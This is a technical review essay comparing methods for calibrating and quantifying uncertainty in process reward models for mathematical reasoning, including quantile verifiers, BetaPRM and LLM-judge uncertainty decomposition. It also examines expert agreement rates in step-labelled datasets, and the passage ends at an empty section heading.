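*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines success probability for a particular reasoner. A typical process reward model receives only the problem and the prefix, so it gives a prefix the same score whether a weak or a strong reasoner will continue it, and that score can't be right for both.

The team tested six small reasoners from 2024 and early 2025, mainly with the verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used 500 competition problems from MATH500 and 60 harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. They measured the success rate from each prefix by sampling eight continuations. They measured error with the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the verifier's estimate and the observed rate, so 0 is perfect.

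On MATH500, the Brier score was 0.241 for Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest reasoner, and 0.101 for Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest, as we'd expect if the verifier's scores suit strong reasoners better. On AIME, however, Llama-3.2-1B has the best Brier score, 0.194, and R1-Qwen-7B, a model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, has the worst, 0.414, although it solves more of the problems than any of the other five reasoners. One possible reason is that Llama's steps contain obvious errors, which the verifier scores low, while R1-Qwen-7B writes plausible steps towards answers that turn out wrong. The verifier overestimates most when a prefix looks much more likely to succeed than it is, which can happen with a fairly capable reasoner too.

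### How many attempts to make

Overestimates matter when a developer uses the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a probability of at least C that one of them is right, the developer needs

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose the reasoner succeeds 20% of the time and the target is a 99% chance that at least one attempt is right. Then log 0.01 / log 0.8 is 20.6, so the reasoner needs 21 attempts. If the verifier estimates the success probability at 0.9, the same formula gives only two attempts, and the actual chance that at least one is right is 36%.

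Park and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem when they applied the rule before the reasoner had written anything, with a target of 99% and a limit of 64 attempts. With the original scores, the rule allotted an average of 1.04 attempts per problem on MATH500, regardless of the reasoner. One attempt is enough only if p is at least 0.99, so the verifier must have given at least 96% of the problems a score that high, even though Llama-3.2-1B solves only 22.6% of MATH500 problems in one attempt.

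A bare problem has no steps that could contain mistakes, so a score near 1 may be reasonable from a verifier that mostly looks for mistakes. The score is an overestimate if it is read as the probability of success. The budgets from a second verifier, Math-Shepherd's, fit this explanation. That verifier learned from counted continuations, and its budgets were about 5.5 attempts per problem. This was still too few for Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 32.1% with this budget and 38.0% with all 64 attempts.

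### Predicting a low estimate as well as a middle one

Even an estimate that is right on average can lead to too few attempts. For example, a verifier might be unable to tell apart a group of prefixes, half with a true success rate of 0.1 and half with 0.9. Their average is 0.5, for which the rule gives seven attempts. Seven attempts are almost always enough at a rate of 0.9 but succeed only 52% of the time at 0.1, so the overall success rate is about 76%, well short of 99%. A cautious developer would plan for 0.1 and allow 44 attempts.

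Park and colleagues therefore train the verifier to predict quantiles of the success rate. They replace its single output with three, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. If the 10% output is accurate, the true rate falls below it one time in ten. The loss for a quantile β is

β · max(0, p̃ − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p̃),

where r is the prediction and p̃ is the observed share of successful continuations. For the 10% quantile, predicting 0.2 too high costs 0.18 and predicting 0.2 too low costs 0.02, so the verifier learns to guess low. The distance between the 10% and 90% outputs shows how uncertain the estimate is.

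The training data came from 500 problems in the MATH training set, with eight solutions to each problem and eight continuations from every prefix. Calibration changed only a small number of the verifier's weights. The calibrated verifiers give different estimates for different reasoners on the same bare problem, so each reasoner needs its own calibrated verifier. Calibration fixes the original fault, but a developer who changes the reasoner has to sample new continuations and calibrate again.

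With only eight continuations, the range between the quantiles reflects both the verifier's uncertainty about the success rate and sampling noise. Even if the verifier had no uncertainty about a success rate of 0.5, the number of successes in eight continuations would vary, with 10% and 90% quantiles of two and six. A verifier that fitted the data perfectly would therefore report a range from 0.25 to 0.75, and planning for 0.25 would mean 17 attempts instead of seven. Park and colleagues note that more continuations would reduce this noise.

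### What calibration achieved

Calibration lowered the Brier score for all six reasoners on both sets of problems. For R1-Qwen-7B, the score fell from 0.148 to 0.083 on MATH500 and from 0.414 to 0.069 on AIME.

The AIME result is less impressive than it looks. R1-Qwen-7B solves only 14% of these problems per attempt, so a verifier that always predicted zero would have a Brier score of about 0.14 at most. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from lowering the scores. But three standard methods that apply one correction to every score did poorly on AIME. The fine-tuned verifier can take the problem into account, which probably explains its advantage. On MATH500, calibration slightly worsened an alternative measure, which groups predictions by size and gives each group equal weight, for two of the six reasoners.

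The table shows how accuracy, in percent, changes when the rule uses the 10% quantile. The original verifier still chose the final answer from the attempts.

| Reasoner and problems | One attempt | 64 attempts | Rule with original scores | Rule with calibrated scores | Average attempts, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 15.0 |
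| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 8.9 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 18.9 | 58.2 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1 | 26.7 | 14.3 | 18.0 | 61.7 |

On MATH500, the calibrated rule saved 36% to 77% of the attempts across the six reasoners and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. On AIME it saved few attempts, because most problems were hard enough to need nearly the full 64.

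For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0% even though the rule used 96% of the attempts. Dropping so few attempts is unlikely to explain the loss of a third of the correct answers, and Qwen-2.5-7B gained seven points with fewer attempts. The fixed-budget scores on AIME all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 60, which suggests they came from a single run, while the adaptive scores are averages over 100 trials. Much of the drop could therefore be due to luck in the single run. Either way, the AIME results are not good evidence that the rule preserves accuracy on hard problems.

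Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for the rule, but it doesn't cover AIME. It assumes that test problems come from the same source as the calibration problems, and AIME problems are harder. It also assumes an unlimited number of attempts and a verifier that always picks a correct answer when there is one. With a target of 99% and the 10% quantile, the guaranteed success rate is at most 89%.

A verifier whose estimates are well calibrated may still be poor at choosing among attempts. ReasonEval-7B was fairly well calibrated from the start, yet when it chose among 64 attempts by R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 62.8%, lower than the 75.6% from a single attempt. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was much worse calibrated but far better at choosing.

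The team also used the rule during beam search, which extends several partial solutions and keeps the best. In this setting, the verifier scores partial solutions instead of the problem alone. With the rule, R1-Qwen-7B scored 87.4% on MATH500 using 37% of the usual computation, compared with 82.8% for ordinary beam search. On AIME, some reasoners scored higher with the rule and others scored lower. The team ran each of these experiments once, so the AIME differences in particular may not replicate.

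### A belief with a mean and a concentration

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (May 2026) builds the sampling noise into the training of its verifier, BetaPRM. The verifier outputs a Beta distribution over the success probability q. The distribution's mean μ serves as the usual score, and its concentration κ is high when the distribution is narrow. In standard notation, the distribution is Beta(α, β), with α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ.

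The concentration κ works roughly like a number of past observations. When μ = 0.5, setting κ = 2 spreads the belief evenly over every rate from 0 to 1. Raising κ to 50 reduces the standard deviation to 0.07, so most of the belief lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

The training data record how many of N continuations from each prefix were successful. If K succeeded, the belief gives that count the probability

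P(K | N) = (N choose K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the Beta function. This is the Beta-Binomial distribution, which allows for doubt about q as well as chance in the sample. Training raises the probability of the observed counts.

Suppose the mean is 0.5 and N is 16. With κ = 2, every count from 0 to 16 has a probability of 5.9%. With κ = 50, a count of 8 has a probability of 17.1%, but a count of 14 has only 0.5%. A narrow belief therefore gives the observed count a higher probability than a wide one when the mean is about right, but a much lower probability when the mean is far off.

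The verifier can learn the concentration κ without labels for it. If many prefixes look alike to the verifier, but half have a true success rate of 0.2 and half have 0.8, their success counts will cluster around 3 and 13 out of 16. A belief with a mean of 0.5 matches this spread if its concentration is about 1.8. If every prefix had a rate of 0.5 instead, the counts would cluster around 8, and training would push the concentration up without limit. κ therefore measures how little the success rate varies among prefixes that the verifier can't distinguish.

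The usual cross-entropy loss against K/N is the binomial log-likelihood of K, apart from a constant and a factor of N, so it already allows for chance in the count. The paper is therefore a little unfair to criticise standard training for treating K/N as the exact success rate. But the loss cannot represent doubt about the rate itself, and κ adds a way to do so.

The team also adds a penalty that discourages confidence when the mean disagrees with the count:

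0.05 · |μ − K/N| · κ.

Training blocks this penalty from changing μ, so it affects only the concentration, κ. The penalty is never negative, so it can only lower κ or leave it unchanged, although the paper describes it as encouraging high concentration when μ and the observed success rate agree. It lowers κ even when μ is exactly right. If the true rate and μ are both 0.5, the number of successes out of 16 will still differ from 8 by about 1.6 on average. The penalty and the likelihood then balance at a concentration of about 20, so the verifier would report a standard deviation of 0.11 even though its estimate was exactly right. The concentration is therefore better for comparing prefixes than as a literal measure of how uncertain the verifier is about the rate. The penalty still seems useful in practice, since removing it lowered average accuracy by 1.02 points in the one model tested.

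### How much of the doubt is chance?

A Beta belief makes it possible to separate doubt about the reasoner's next attempt from doubt about the reasoner's success rate. Score the next attempt 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The variance of that outcome is μ(1 − μ), and it splits as

μ(1 − μ) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q).

The term E[q(1 − q)] is the variance that would remain, on average, if the true rate were known. The term Var(q), equal to μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1), is the variance of the belief and measures the verifier's uncertainty about the rate.

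| Mean | Concentration | Total | Expected chance variance | Variance of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.002 |

The score alone determines the total, which is why it can't distinguish a verifier that knows the odds from one that doesn't.

If the verifier's belief starts with a mean of 0.5 and a concentration of 2, and 8 of 16 new continuations succeed, its concentration rises to 18 and its variance falls from 0.083 to 0.013. The expected chance variance rises to 0.237. The next attempt is as unpredictable as before, but almost all of the remaining uncertainty now comes from chance variation in the reasoner's attempts.

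The variance of the belief is always a fraction 1/(κ + 1) of the total variance. At a mean of 0.5 and a concentration κ of 2, this fraction is only a third, even though the verifier knows nothing about the rate. Wimmer and colleagues raised this difficulty. Ignorance accounts for more than half of the total only when κ is below 1, and at a mean of 0.5 the belief then favors rates near 0 and 1.

Such a belief makes sense once the reasoner has written its final answer. If the verifier can't tell whether that answer is right, the concentration of its belief should be close to zero, and nearly all of the variance should come from the belief. Early in a hard problem, however, a verifier's confident estimate of a 50% chance of success can be well justified.

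### Choosing solutions with two numbers

The BetaPRM team trained verifiers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used VisualPRM400K-v1.1, a dataset of problems with pictures, because it was the only public dataset they knew of that includes the number of successes for each prefix. It has about 3.2 million steps, with 16 continuations from each prefix. Each verifier chose among InternVL2.5-8B's 16 solutions to each mathematical problem from four benchmarks.

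The standard verifier picks the solution with the highest average score. BetaPRM uses the same average but subtracts a penalty for the share of steps where the belief is wide. The table shows the average gain in final-answer accuracy over the standard verifier and each verifier's F1 at detecting human-marked errors in steps.

| Starting model | Gain in accuracy | Error detection, standard | Error detection, BetaPRM |
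|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 1.29 | 61.90 | 61.90 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.46 | 60.69 | 61.85 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.37 | 61.54 | 60.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.66 | 62.23 | 62.91 |

The accuracy gains are all in the same direction, but there are two reasons to be cautious about them. The team chose the penalty size and the threshold for a wide belief from 15 combinations, without naming a separate set of problems for the choice. The standard verifier had no similar settings to tune. Some of the benchmarks are also small. The OlympiadBench scores are consistent with a set of 150 problems, and the same BetaPRM selection scores 25.66 on MathVision in one of the paper's comparisons and 25.00 in another.

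The gains also reflect both a change in the training loss and a new way of choosing solutions. The team could have measured how much the concentration contributes by choosing solutions using BetaPRM's mean alone.

Error detection barely changed, which is unsurprising because the concentration describes how reliable the verifier's estimate of the chance of success is, while the human labels record whether each step is correct. BetaPRM should give a high mean and a high concentration for an invalid step that doesn't change the final answer, like the division by x.

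### Stopping early and repairing a solution

The team also used the concentration to decide when to stop sampling, a method they called Adaptive Computation Allocation. The reasoner first writes four solutions. Each solution's score is the average of μ − 0.5σ over its steps, where σ is the standard deviation of the belief. The method then puts an interval around each score that extends 0.3 times the average σ in each direction. Sampling stops if the highest-scoring solution's interval lies entirely above all the others.

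Suppose the leader scores 0.80 with an average σ of 0.05, so its interval starts at 0.785. A rival scores 0.74. If the rival's average σ is 0.10, its interval ends at 0.77, and sampling stops. If its average σ is 0.20, the interval ends at 0.80, and sampling continues.

When sampling continues, the method returns to the rival solution with the highest upper limit. It picks the earliest step where μ − σ is below 0.3, or the most uncertain step if no step is below 0.3. It keeps the text before that step and samples four new continuations from there. It repeats this until one solution is clearly ahead or there are 16 solutions in total.

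With two of the verifiers, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens (the units of text that language models produce) than writing 16 solutions from scratch. Accuracy also rose on all four benchmarks, by 0.66 to 1.98 points. Without early stopping, accuracy was never higher than with 16 fresh solutions. The team suggests that extra candidates give an imperfect verifier more chances to choose badly.

### Is the learned concentration better than the score alone?

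A standard verifier's score already gives a rough measure of doubt, because μ(1 − μ) is largest when μ is 0.5. To test whether the concentration adds anything, the team ran the same procedure with a standard verifier, using √(μ(1 − μ)) in place of the learned σ. BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and used fewer tokens in seven. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OlympiadBench, it used 928,000 tokens and the standard verifier used 915,000, although the paper's text claims savings in every setting.

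This comparison probably makes the learned concentration look better than it is. The proxy equals BetaPRM's formula for σ with κ set to zero, so it is always larger than the learned σ for the same mean. At μ = 0.8, the proxy is 0.40, while a concentration of 15 gives 0.10. If the team kept the stopping rule's constants the same, as the description suggests, the proxy's intervals would be several times as wide and sampling would stop less often. The higher token use could therefore come from the proxy's size rather than from a failure to identify the doubtful prefixes. The two verifiers were also trained differently, so their means differ as well.

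A better control would give every prefix BetaPRM's average concentration. If the learned concentrations still did better, they would have to contain information about individual prefixes.

### Would it hold on unfamiliar problems?

A measure of the estimate's reliability is most useful on problems unlike those in the training data, where the estimate of success is most likely to be wrong. But BetaPRM's training does not ensure that the concentration, κ, will be lower on those problems. The verifier calculates κ from its internal representation of the prefix, using a small layer trained on familiar examples. If an unfamiliar problem produces a representation similar to that of an easy one, the verifier will report a high mean and a high concentration. The linear head in *RewardUQ*, by contrast, gives a higher uncertainty the further a representation is from those of the training examples,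 but this too works only if unfamiliar problems produce different representations.

The existing tests don't settle the matter. The BetaPRM team judged the concentration by how much it improved the choice of solutions to math problems with pictures, and the training data also included such problems. Park and colleagues tested on harder problems than they trained on, but their Brier scores measure only the middle estimate. The rule allocated nearly all 64 attempts on AIME, which shows that the 10% quantiles were low there, but not that the true success rate fell below them one time in ten.

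A direct test would take prefixes from a new subject, sample a few hundred continuations from each and compare the observed success rates with the verifier's beliefs. If the concentration works, it should be lower on the new subject, and about one in five observed rates should fall outside the central 80% of the corresponding belief. The regulariser could hide some overconfidence on new problems, because it makes beliefs wider than they should be on familiar ones.

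### Correct steps that lead nowhere

Park and colleagues and the BetaPRM team both treat the score as a probability of success. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate score for step correctness, because a verifier can be certain that a step is correct even when the solution is making no progress.

In an example from OlympiadBench, a sequence starts at a positive integer a, and each term is twice the previous one plus 1. Each term x gives a number 2ˣ − 1, and the question is how many of these numbers, counting from the start, can all be prime. The answer is 2. A search that ranked partial solutions by step correctness alone kept writing out more of the sequence: 2a + 1, then 4a + 3, then 8a + 7. By the eleventh step it had reached 1048576a + 1048575. The verifier correctly scored almost every one of these steps at 1.000, because the algebra is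 right. The solution that found the answer used arguments about prime numbers, and its steps scored lower, between 0.90 and 0.99.

The verifier has almost no doubt about the correctness of the useless steps, so no measure of its uncertainty about the algebra would have shown that they were useless. Detecting this requires an estimate of the reasoner's chance of future success.

A short derivation shows how the two scores fit together. Suppose we want the reasoner to write solutions as it normally would, but only those that are correct throughout. By Bayes' rule, the probability of choosing a step y next should be proportional to

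P(y) × V(y) × Q(y),

where P(y) is the probability that the reasoner writes the step, V(y) is the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are, and Q(y) is the probability that the rest of the solution is correct. If two steps are equally likely and one has V = 0.99 and Q = 0.1 while the other has V = 0.9 and Q = 0.6, the products of V and Q are 0.10 and 0.54. The method should choose the second step about five times as often, although the verifier is less sure that it is correct.

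In practice, Fadeeva and colleagues replace Q with a learned estimate of the chance of reaching the right final answer. They use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for V and fine-tune the last four layers of a copy to predict the share of ten continuations that succeed. An error that ruins the solution now lowers both scores, so the product counts it twice. The product is also low for an invalid step that doesn't affect the answer, like the division by x, and for pointless expansion, so a developer has to look at the two scores separately to know what is wrong.

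The method uses the scores to decide at random whether to accept each step the reasoner proposes. The probability of acceptance is (V × Q)ᵅ, where a larger α means more trust in the verifier. At α = 10, a product of 0.9 gives a 35% chance of acceptance, and a product of 0.5 gives 0.1%. After five rejections, the method picks one of the five rejected steps, favoring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the answer. Because the choice is random, a single bad score is less likely to affect all five solutions in the same way.

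### Do both scores help?

The team tested the method on five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, using small reasoners from 2024 and 2025. The table gives average accuracy. The last row shows results with ReProbe, a small verifier that reads the reasoner's internal state.

| Reasoner | New method, α = 10 | New method, best α | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
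| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 63.1 | 63.1 | 60.7, beam search with a vote |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.5 | 63.3 | 61.1, beam search with a vote |
| Gemma3 4B | 69.7 | 70.4 | 70.2, vote weighted by the verifier |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, ReProbe | 54.9 | 56.2 | 55.5, majority vote |

The method comes first in every row if we choose the best of four values of α after seeing the results. If we fix α at 10, the best value for the main experiment, the method narrowly loses in the last two rows. With Llama 3.2 3B, it also generated about twice as many tokens as the strongest alternative.

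The team removed one score at a time to see what each contributes. The table below combines these results with the main ones for Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B.

| Search method | Step correctness only | Future success only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 46.0 | 58.7 | 53.6 |
| Beam search with a vote | 57.0 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| New method, α = 5 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| New method, α = 10 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 63.1 |

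The evidence that a search needs both scores to find right answers is weak. In the new method, using both beats the better single score by only 0.9 points at α = 5 and 0.7 points at α = 10. Fadeeva and colleagues also report that the combination improves beam search over step correctness alone, but in ordinary beam search, future success alone beat the combination by five points. With a vote, adding step correctness to future success made almost no difference.

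The reason to keep the two apart is stronger when the reasoning itself matters, as one of the team's failure cases shows. The question is whether the word "pink" would be on a dictionary page headed "parrot – property". The answer is yes, because "pink" falls between those words alphabetically. Two of the reasoner's solutions reached the right answer for bad reasons. One was an argument that "pink" would not be on the page, followed by the answer "yes", and the other was based on the word being common in dictionaries. The verifier scored them 0.001 and 0.074. It gave 0.416 to a third solution, which had the answer "no" on the grounds that "pink" has nothing to do with parrots or property. The vote weighted by the verifier's scores was wrong, although a plain majority vote was right.

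Fadeeva and colleagues present this as a case of a verifier poorly suited to the task. The 0.416 is certainly too high, but the two low scores are fair judgements of the reasoning. They look like mistakes only if the verifier's job is to predict whether the final answer is correct.

This method estimates the chance of future success but does not measure how reliable that estimate is. An estimate of 0.3 may mean that the reasoner succeeds three times in ten, or that the prefix is unlike anything in the predictor's training data, and the method does not distinguish the two cases. Fadeeva and colleagues trained the predictor for a fixed reasoner, so its estimates may also be wrong for a different one. They already count successes out of ten for every training prefix, which is the kind of data BetaPRM needs to learn a concentration.

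## Expert disagreement and the verifier's ignorance

BetaPRM forms a belief about a reasoner's success rate, such as how many of 16 continuations will reach the right answer. A verifier can form the same kind of belief about how many of 16 experts would mark a step valid. As with the success rate, a score of 0.5 may reflect either confidence that the experts are evenly split or ignorance of how they are split. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Ryan Lail, September 2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart. Lail, the sole author, works at Composo AI, a company that sells evaluation. He tested the method on dice and on pairs of sentences, but not on reasoning steps.

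### When a split is the right answer

Suppose 60 of 100 experts would mark a step valid and 40 would mark it invalid, because they disagree about how much justification it needs. A verifier that represents the whole pool should predict 0.6 for valid and 0.4 for invalid instead of choosing one label. This is called distributional judging. Lail measures the verifier's error by the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares of each label, which ranges from 0 to 2. Here, predicting 0.6 for valid gives an error of 0, while predicting 0.99 gives an error of 0.78.

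A benchmark that keeps only the majority label would penalise the better prediction, 0.6. The majority label is "valid" for every step like this one, so a score of 0.6 looks underconfident. If a developer rescaled the scores to fix this, the verifier would predict unanimous agreement on steps that experts disagree about.

Matching the experts is a less obvious goal in mathematics. Suppose 30 of 100 experts call a step valid because they miss that dividing x² = 5x by x loses the solution x = 0. A verifier that predicts 0.3 for "valid" has an error of 0 when scored against their judgments, but the step is invalid, and 0.3 is only the share of experts who made the mistake. So whether the experts' distribution is worth predicting depends on why they disagree.

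### Trust as a number of imaginary labels

Lail starts from the verifier's predicted distribution q over the possible labels. A number λ, the trust, sets how many expert labels the prediction is worth. If experts have already labelled the item, their counts c are simply added:

α = λq + c.

The result defines a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two labels. It describes what the whole pool of experts might think.

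For example, a verifier predicts that 80% of experts would call a step valid. With a trust of 5, the prediction counts as four "valid" labels and one "invalid" label. Three experts then check the step, and one calls it valid and two call it invalid. The totals become five "valid" and three "invalid", so the new estimate is that 62.5% of experts would call the step valid.

Write p for the pool's true distribution, m for the mean of the belief about it, and y for the label the next expert would give. The entropy of m then splits as

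H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p).

The first term is the disagreement we should expect among the experts, which is the aleatoric part. The second is how much one more label would reveal about the pool, which is the epistemic part. This is the entropy formula used with ensembles, except that the belief replaces the members. The first term has a closed form,

E[H(p)] = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σⱼ mⱼ ψ(αⱼ + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function and α₀ is the trust plus the number of labels. The split therefore needs no further calls to the verifier.

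The table gives some examples in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats).

| Belief | Total | Expected disagreement | Ignorance of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 |
| Beta(4, 1), before the three labels | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.084 |
| Beta(5, 3), after the three labels | 0.662 | 0.603 | 0.058 |

Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 10) both have a mean of 0.5, so their total uncertainty is the same. But Beta(1, 1) rests on evidence equivalent to two labels and Beta(10, 10) on evidence equivalent to twenty, and the epistemic part of the uncertainty is eight times smaller for Beta(10, 10). Lail also derives the value of one more label under squared-error loss, which is 49 times as high for Beta(1, 1) as for Beta(10, 10).

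In the example with three experts, the labels raised the total entropy but lowered the verifier's ignorance. Someone who used total entropy to choose which steps to send to experts would now give this step higher priority, even though it has less need of another label.

A regression computes the trust from inputs that include how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, the verifier's stated confidence, the number of labels, and how closely the item resembles those that experts have labelled. The regression learns from label counts much as BetaPRM learns its concentration, so the trust falls if the experts' labels differ from the predictions by more than chance would explain.

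The probability of an item's first label is the verifier's prediction, whatever the trust, so only items with at least two labels are informative for the regression. Most published step labels are the only label for their step.

The formula also does badly when the verifier is confidently wrong. A prediction of 0.99 has a total entropy of 0.056 nats, and the epistemic part can't exceed the total. Even with almost no trust, the item therefore looks well understood until an expert contradicts the prediction. Because many step verifiers output probabilities close to 0 or 1, developers would have to ask the verifier to forecast the experts' labels instead of reusing the verdict probability.

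### Five hundred dice

To check the two parts separately, Lail needed items whose true disagreement was known. He used 500 simulated three-sided dice. Each die stood for a pool of experts, and each roll stood for one expert's label. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. Each description gave no information, weak information, the direction of the bias, or strong information. Lail then revealed between 0 and 10 rolls per die as labels.

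The aleatoric estimate mostly tracked the true disagreement, and the epistemic estimate mostly tracked the true error. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true disagreement and −0.12 with the true error. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true disagreement. As more rolls were revealed, the average epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the average aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, a little under the true value of 0.892.

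However, Lail included the type of description each die had, one of four, as an input to the regression, which is nearly the same as including how much information the verifier had. Nobody would have such a clean signal for a step in a proof. Total entropy also tracked the error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.57, because GPT-5.6 Terra predicted equal chances for every face when it had no information about the die. Differences between ways of choosing dice to label were too noisy to interpret.

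Lail also showed the model the revealed rolls and let it update its own prediction. He writes that this did worse than adding the rolls by formula, but the errors he gives are about equal, at 0.258 for the model and 0.262 for the formula with the description type included. Without it, the formula's error was 0.307.

### Stated confidence

It would be much simpler to ask the verifier how confident it is. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each prediction about the dice:

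| Description | Average error (0 to 2) | Stated confidence | Spread across three wordings of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 | 0.0002 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.0008 |
| Direction of the bias | 0.41 | 59.1 | 0.0018 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 | 0.0006 |

(Another table in the paper gives 0.34 for the third error.) The model was most confident when it had no information, and its confidence was only 14.8 when its predictions were almost perfect. Across individual dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.22. Giving extra labels to the dice with the lowest confidence worked no better than giving them to dice chosen at random.

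The model may have understood the question differently. With no information, equal chances are the best available guess, and 90.9 may be its confidence in that guess. With strong information, 14.8 might reflect how unpredictable a single roll is. If so, a better prompt could help, and Lail tried only one prompt design. The last column is harder to explain this way. When the model had no information, its predictions were the same to about the third decimal place however the prompt was worded, so a stable answer did not indicate knowledge.

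Misleading confidence can still be useful if it misleads consistently. In one of Lail's simulations, the stated confidence was inverted, and the regression learned the inverse relationship and performed just as well. The method failed when the confidence carried no information and the quality of the predictions varied. Its advantage over total entropy then shrank from about 50 percentage points to 3.6.

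### Real disagreement between people

In the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 annotators judged whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra predict how the annotators split on 3,113 pairs. He kept half of each pair's labels for scoring and showed the model between 0 and 10 of the others. The model's average error was 0.458. Two random halves of the same 100 annotators differ by 0.158, so the model was far from the best possible score, yet its stated confidence averaged 90.3.

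He then chose a tenth of the pairs, 311 in all, to send for more labels, and measured how much error the labels removed.

| How the pairs were chosen | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Epistemic part | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Estimated value of one more label | 12.7 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Entropy of the verifier's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Entropy after adding the labels | 6.9 |

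The epistemic part removed 83% more error than the entropy of the prediction, the comparison made in the paper's abstract. But that entropy is a weak baseline, because it did no better than random choice. Picking the pairs with the fewest labels, which requires no model of uncertainty, did almost as well as the epistemic part (a difference of 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1).

The near-tie arose because the fitted trust was almost the same for every pair, with each prediction worth about five labels. Lail notes that if trust doesn't vary, the evidence behind an estimate depends only on the number of labels, so the epistemic ranking largely follows the label count. He also reports that his planned main comparison, between the estimated value of one more label and entropy, was inconclusive. The 15.0 comes from one of seven rules, so some of its lead may be luck.

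The ChaosNLI experiment used uneven label counts by design, but a verifier checking a new solution usually has no expert labels for any step. The label-count rule doesn't help in that case, and if trust is also uniform, the epistemic part and the total entropy rank the steps almost identically. Any benefit for step verifiers would have to come from trust that varies from step to step, which the experiment did not test.

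### How often do experts disagree about a step?

If experts nearly always agreed on how to judge a step, there would be little aleatoric uncertainty to separate. The main step-level datasets give only partial evidence of how often experts agree, mostly because their makers wanted one reliable label per item and so tried to remove disagreement.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed figures. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined until three agreed. *ProcessBench* discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. About 30% of solutions were discarded, nearly all for this reason. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained.

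| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Across all the solutions kept, the first three experts agreed on 66%. With the discarded solutions included, the figure is probably below half. These figures overstate how much the experts disagreed about whether a solution was valid, because two experts can agree that a solution is wrong and still place the error at different steps. For a sound solution, the only right label is "no error", which helps to explain the higher agreement in the last column.

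For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues used one round of annotation followed by three rounds of review to resolve disagreements, so each step has one final label. Their guidelines show that the step marked wrong can depend on convention. If a proof omits a necessary case, no sentence in it is false, but annotators were told to mark the final step as wrong. An expert without that instruction might reasonably choose another step or none.

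To check the quality of PRM800K's labels, Lightman and colleagues gave each labeller 30 test questions and admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. They kept mixing in test questions later and removed labellers whose work got worse. The 75% is an entry requirement, so it doesn't measure how often two labellers agreed. But different labellers answered the same test questions, and the unfiltered public release includes those labels, so someone could probably calculate an agreement rate without collecting new data.

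REVEAL, which covers general-knowledge questions, is the closest thing to a dataset of disagreement about steps. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) released all five labels they collected for each step, along with the annotators' written reasons. On whether a step follows logically from the earlier ones, annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Since roughly one logical step in eight was wrong, that corresponds to two annotators agreeing about 88% of the time.

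The team set aside 18% of the answers because fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label for at least one step. Only 52 of about 1,550 logical steps failed this test, but this count understates how often annotators disagreed about logic. There were only two possible verdicts on logic, so at least three of the five annotators had to agree unless some gave no verdict. A step that split the annotators three to two therefore counted as agreed.

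### Oversights and differing standards

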